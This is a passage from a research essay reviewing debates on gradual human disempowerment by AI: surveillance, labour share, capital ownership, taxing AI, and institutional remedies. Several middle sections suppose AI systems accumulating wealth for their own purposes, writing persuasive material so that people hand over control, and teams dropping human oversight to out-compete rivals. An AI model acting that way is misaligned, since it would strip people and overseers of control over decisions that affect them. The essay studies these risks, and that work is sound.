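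A ruler might prefer to do without the officials altogether. In 2026, according to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The year before, a Russian minister told a forum that AI could replace half the country's officials or slightly more. Such announcements are weak evidence of what governments can do. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) saw little sign in September of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon, which has more money to spend on one than almost anyone.

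Police use of AI is further along. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* quotes the head of Russia's Investigative Committee as saying that software now searches terabytes of video and identifies hundreds of suspects. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* says that surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, but expresses doubt that AI settles the contest between autocracy and democracy.

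Surveillance systems make mistakes, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better engineering won't remove the problem. A government that uses software to predict who is dangerous has to choose how suspicious someone must look before the software flags them. Suppose a hypothetical city of a million people contains 100 serious plotters, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police get about 10,100 names, and only 90 are plotters. If they raise the threshold, they will harass fewer innocent people but miss more plotters.

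Anastasopoulos and Lian think this choice makes governments swing between harsh control and sudden retreat. They cite China's "zero covid" policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for almost three years. In November 2022, protests spread across the country. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which were hard to punish as dissent. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

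The statistical point is sound, but how politically damaging false alarms are depends on how much leverage people have over the government. Arresting 10,000 innocent people is damaging for a government that needs their work and needs human police officers to make the arrests. It would be much less damaging for a fully automated state. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) stresses that detecting a dissident is different from enforcing an order against one, and that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong objection to the idea that surveillance alone frees a ruler from needing people, but it would lose most of its strength if machines did the enforcing.

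Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Foreign Affairs* that even then, a ruler would depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the machines. Because the ruler can't judge their work, the engineers could delay warnings or hide a conspiracy without being noticed. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the imperial guards who came to decide who ruled Rome. Russia seems to have recognised how much it needs such people. When computer specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes. It had to make these offers to the whole profession because nobody could predict which engineers the state would need.

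This makes it less likely that a dictator could rule entirely alone. It is much less reassuring for ordinary citizens, since the praetorians chose emperors without giving other Romans a vote. The argument also depends on AI systems needing human maintainers for the foreseeable future. Gunitsky mentions an AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

AI can also help people who oppose their governments. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that new technology makes corruption harder to hide and protest easier to organise. They cite Hungary, where voters removed a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. But the protesters they describe in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media, so these two cases are weak evidence about AI. Both governments also still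 relied on human police and soldiers. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score for digital repression across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they think the spread of AI was a big factor.

Von Knebel (2026) reviewed explanations of how democracies arose and lasted in *Tearing at the Seams?* and concluded that the automation of labour and the inequality it may bring threaten them most, with automated armies and easier repression contributing. The dangers from automated labour and automated armies probably depend on each other, because a government has to be careful how it treats people if it still needs their labour or if its soldiers might refuse orders.

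### Whether governments already need people less

Wages might give little warning that people were about to lose their economic leverage. Dorrell summarises a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh of what happens as machines take over more tasks. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. But wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and machines reach it.

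Wages can rise before they collapse because automating one part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Suppose a firm needs some people to draft contracts and others to check them. Once AI can draft contracts cheaply, each checker can help produce ten times as many, and the firm will pay well for good checkers. When AI can check the contracts too, the firm has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. In the model, wages can also fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment creates demand for displaced workers.

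The model can't predict whether or when machines will reach the limit. Dorrell also cites the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks people may prefer human artists and teachers, or feel obliged to keep a person involved in medicine and politics. But if Korinek and Suh are roughly right, rising pay isn't evidence that people's position is secure.

The US labour share has been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the same series peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. A Commerce Department measure that covers the whole economy is lower still, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%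 in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. Corporate profits reached a record share at the same time, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

AI cannot have caused most of this decline. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, dates its start to 2001 in a speech that EconoTimes covered in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may have contributed recently, but the Bureau's figures don't show businesses using less human labor, since hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter. Hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers became slightly better off but their share of income fell. Relative disempowerment would look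 like this in its early stages, but weak unions or powerful employers could produce the same pattern without AI.

Tax figures bear more directly on the rentier-state argument, and they show that governments still depend heavily on people's work. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. The American government is therefore much closer to the hypothetical government that gets 80 of its 100 from citizens than to the one that gets 10. Workers receive only about half of the country's income, but they account for a larger share of revenue because the government taxes work more heavily than machines. Dorrell cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that taxes add around 25% to the cost of employing someone but only 5% to the cost of equipment and software, which gives companies a reason to replace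 the workers the government depends on for revenue.

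## What could replace the power that comes from being needed

If AI ended governments' dependence on people's work and taxes, people would need some other way to protect their interests. Property is the simplest candidate, since landlords and shareholders already live well without anyone needing their labour.

### Owning capital

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. But he argues that if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. The owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could quickly run more of them, and competition might push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Failing that, governments could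 tax their earnings at more than 50%. Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much, so economic power would become very concentrated, but humans would still hold it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against this idea in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Industrialisation needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, so the aristocrats seemed perfectly placed to profit from it. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. Kulveit and colleagues cite this argument, giving the English aristocracy as the example.

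Millidge thinks the aristocrats lost out partly because the most valuable assets changed from farmland to factories, which newcomers mostly built. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. But he had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. Investing in the whole stock market wouldn't solve the problem today, because much of the growth comes from new companies that outsiders can't easily buy into. Shareholders also have much less control over a company than its managers do, and that gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked faster and knew more.

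People could lose their position in this way while getting richer, as Millidge acknowledges. Suppose people own everything at first and their wealth grows by 20% a year, but total wealth grows by 30% because AI systems have begun to accumulate some of their own. After ten years people are about six times as rich but own only 45% of the total. The argument fails if people's investments grow as fast as the rest of the economy.

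When the essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their position, and that nobles made up 7 or 8% of Spain's population in 1768. A better objection was that the aristocrats had to rely on industrialists and workers with interests of their own. If the aristocrats had owned a tenth of the capital, and a tenth of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept their share. AI that reliably served its owners would put them in that position.

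Another commenter agreed that people would probably lose power but thought this wouldn't have to be bad if it happened peacefully, because AI systems might deserve a share of the future just as human children do. Someone replied that whoever took over might not show humans the same consideration.

One of the paper's co-authors replied to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with good financial advice. But another commenter pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would make people with access to the best investments richer than everyone else, but wouldn't necessarily give AI an advantage.

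The security of property is a bigger problem. Davidson asked why it would matter more than it does now, since every fortune already depends on state protection. The co-author replied that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. This seems right, so owning capital can replace the income from a job but not the security of being able to find another.

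Capital also protects only people who have some. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the blog No Set Gauge, which compares the best case to a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

### AI that does what its owners want

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. He can see how most people might lose their influence, but not how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose theirs. They would have truthful AI to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe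 caused by misaligned AI.

Other critics of the paper made a similar argument about companies. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they would vote against any arrangement that their AI advisers warned would take it away. They could still let AI make the decisions, as long as they chose how to spend the profits. If these critics are right, humanity as a whole would keep control, but that would do little to help people who aren't on the board.

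Kulveit replied to Davidson that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity would want after long reflection, he agrees that the problem mostly goes away. But if it means that AI does what its developers want and approve of, he thinks people could still lose control, because AI in a ministry or a company would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If AI served the US government, its human leaders would end up rubber-stamping decisions. If AI served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

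His example is the British monarchy. Officials still do many things in the king's name, and Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from organisations that collected customs from about the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over the money and could spend it. Today's king has very little say over the money the authority collects.

Davidson asked why human leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter disputed the history, saying that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the American colonies revolted over taxes. After the French beheaded Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to agree when Parliament peacefully asked for the rest of their powers. The AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender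 of others, which is much closer to the traditional scenario than to a gradual one.

The objection is good. The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that rulers lose power when nobody is trying to take it. People who wanted the kings' power took it, and they had leverage because the kings needed their money, as in Tilly's account of taxation.

The same commenter suggested a closer parallel. In the 18th century, most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them became convinced that they should give up power. AI could likewise write most of what people read and persuade them to hand over control. But the commenter doubted that this would work as well for AI. The French court read Voltaire because hardly any royalist was as witty, whereas people who favoured human control could get AI to write equally engaging material,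 perhaps with only 1% of the money.

Competition is a better reason to think that even powerful people could lose control. In another discussion of the paper, a defender of its argument imagined two rival teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If keeping humans in charge makes a team weaker and only the stronger team survives, the first team wins and its humans no longer run it. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and the argument does depend on only one surviving. Two armies at war might have to give up human control as the first team did, but two countries that trade with each other could probably tolerate some inefficiency.

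Davidson thinks a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly could agree to compete less. A co-author is less hopeful, because leaders might knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and lets AI take over afterwards. He also expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so companies may know how to align their systems and still not do it.

### Public claims on AI income

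Taxes could give a share of AI income to people who own no capital, but governments would have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the most a government can raise from taxing work, as a share of output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut back their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital gets 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital gets 90%.

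Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes from work to spending. A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it taxes people who live off investments without discouraging them from investing more. But if AI systems eventually owned most capital and used it for their own purposes, a tax on human spending would miss much of the economy. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. Taking more each year gives people more to spend now but leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, and under other plausible assumptions it is about 11%. These calculations assume a government that can collect the tax and wants to spend it on people, and the rentier-state argument gives reasons to doubt that it would want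 to.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents on every $1 of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where the customer is, which would help countries that buy their AI from abroad.

This is a proposal for research, and parts of it don't work yet. AI companies could under-report their tokens, so the cloud companies that run the models would check the numbers. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, an idea from Norway's oil taxes. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved either problem, so for now auditors would need access to the models' inner workings. Companies that ran open models on their own computers could escape the tax. The United States might also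 retaliate; it threatened tariffs when other countries taxed digital services.

The tax would also exempt businesses that use AI to produce other goods or services, because Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing investment at this stage. An accountancy firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would therefore pay no token tax. A general sales tax could recover some of the money when the firm's customers paid their bills, but a token tax alone would leave much of the work that AI takes over untaxed.

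Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before AI revenue removes their incentive to look after people. They use rentier states as evidence but wrongly say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's welfare state is one of the best-known counterexamples.

Governments could also give people a share of ownership. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds, windfall clauses (promises by companies to share exceptional profits) and Universal Basic Capital, in which everyone owns shares in AI companies. One advantage is that the shares become more valuable the more AI transforms the economy, so nobody has to predict how powerful it will become.

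All of these schemes could keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy for lost influence over one part of society can make people depend more on another. If the state replaces people's lost wages, for example, it gains leverage over them because it can threaten to stop paying.

How much leverage a government gains by providing people's income depends on what it has to do to take that income away. A government that sets a payment each year can let inflation erode it or attach conditions to it. If people own shares outright, the government has to pass a law to take them, which is much harder to do quietly. Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns, so that the government wouldn't have to redistribute income every year. People would still need the government to protect their property, but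 they would depend on it less than if it paid them directly.

Governments have tried public funds and dividends, though not on this scale. Norway has an oil fund, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. But most adults in both places still work, so neither shows how a government would behave if it were most people's only source of income.

### Stronger political institutions

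People would need political power to keep any of these payments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to protect that power, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem. They want to track AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand, alongside the labour share, which governments already publish. Most of these measures are still only ideas. These measures could warn people, but people would still need enough power to act on the warning.

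Another proposal is to limit what AI may do, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting AI's ownership of assets. Some limits already exist. AI systems can't legally own property, the EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, and Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI through a strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, perhaps by paying someone to approve whatever the AI recommends. Countries with strict rules could also fall behind countries without them.

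Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that could argue for each person's interests and keep up with other AI. Davidson thinks that giving everyone such a delegate could solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated government. The idea is largely untested, and a company or government that ran millions of delegates could influence millions of citizens at once. Kulveit and colleagues warn that more direct democracy could also make good government depend more on culture, because a state that followed public opinion more closely would be more exposed if AI changed that opinion for the worse.

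Drago and Laine would try to prevent AI disasters without concentrating control of the technology, spread AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and make institutions more democratic. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. But they also quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, as saying that Norway's success would be hard to copy without the institutions the country had before it found oil.

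Taxes could help keep people productive. Korinek and Lockwood describe a proposal by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz to tax technology that displaces workers, which would give companies more reason to develop tools that help workers. But the tax stops working once people's labour has lost most of its value, so governments would have to introduce it early.

### Whether people could respond in time

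Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might leave people no time to respond, but a gradual process would let them see what was going wrong and use powerful AI to fix it. In the extreme case where everyone was about to lose everything, they would all have a strong reason to stop it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also doubts that society would drift into disempowerment. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that could slow it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and residents are resisting data centres. The workers at risk this time are often highly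 skilled and may be better at organising. Countries will also respond differently, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb the shock.

He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. Such an upheaval could change how companies develop AI or stop them from developing it further.

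This is a fair criticism of an account in which people do little but adapt. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but mainly to argue that automated security forces could prevent it. Resistance can fail, though. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that governments might suppress a revolt against AI and entrench the existing order for decades. The Luddites also lived in an economy that still needed millions of workers, an advantage that people protesting against AI might not have.

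Davidson's case for waiting is stronger for some remedies than for others. Governments can wait until AI systems own capital to work out the best way to tax it. But strikes, and taxes that favour human labour, work only while that labour is valuable, and voters will find it easier to secure shares or legal protections while the government still needs their taxes. Voters may not get a clear warning, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise until shortly before they collapse.
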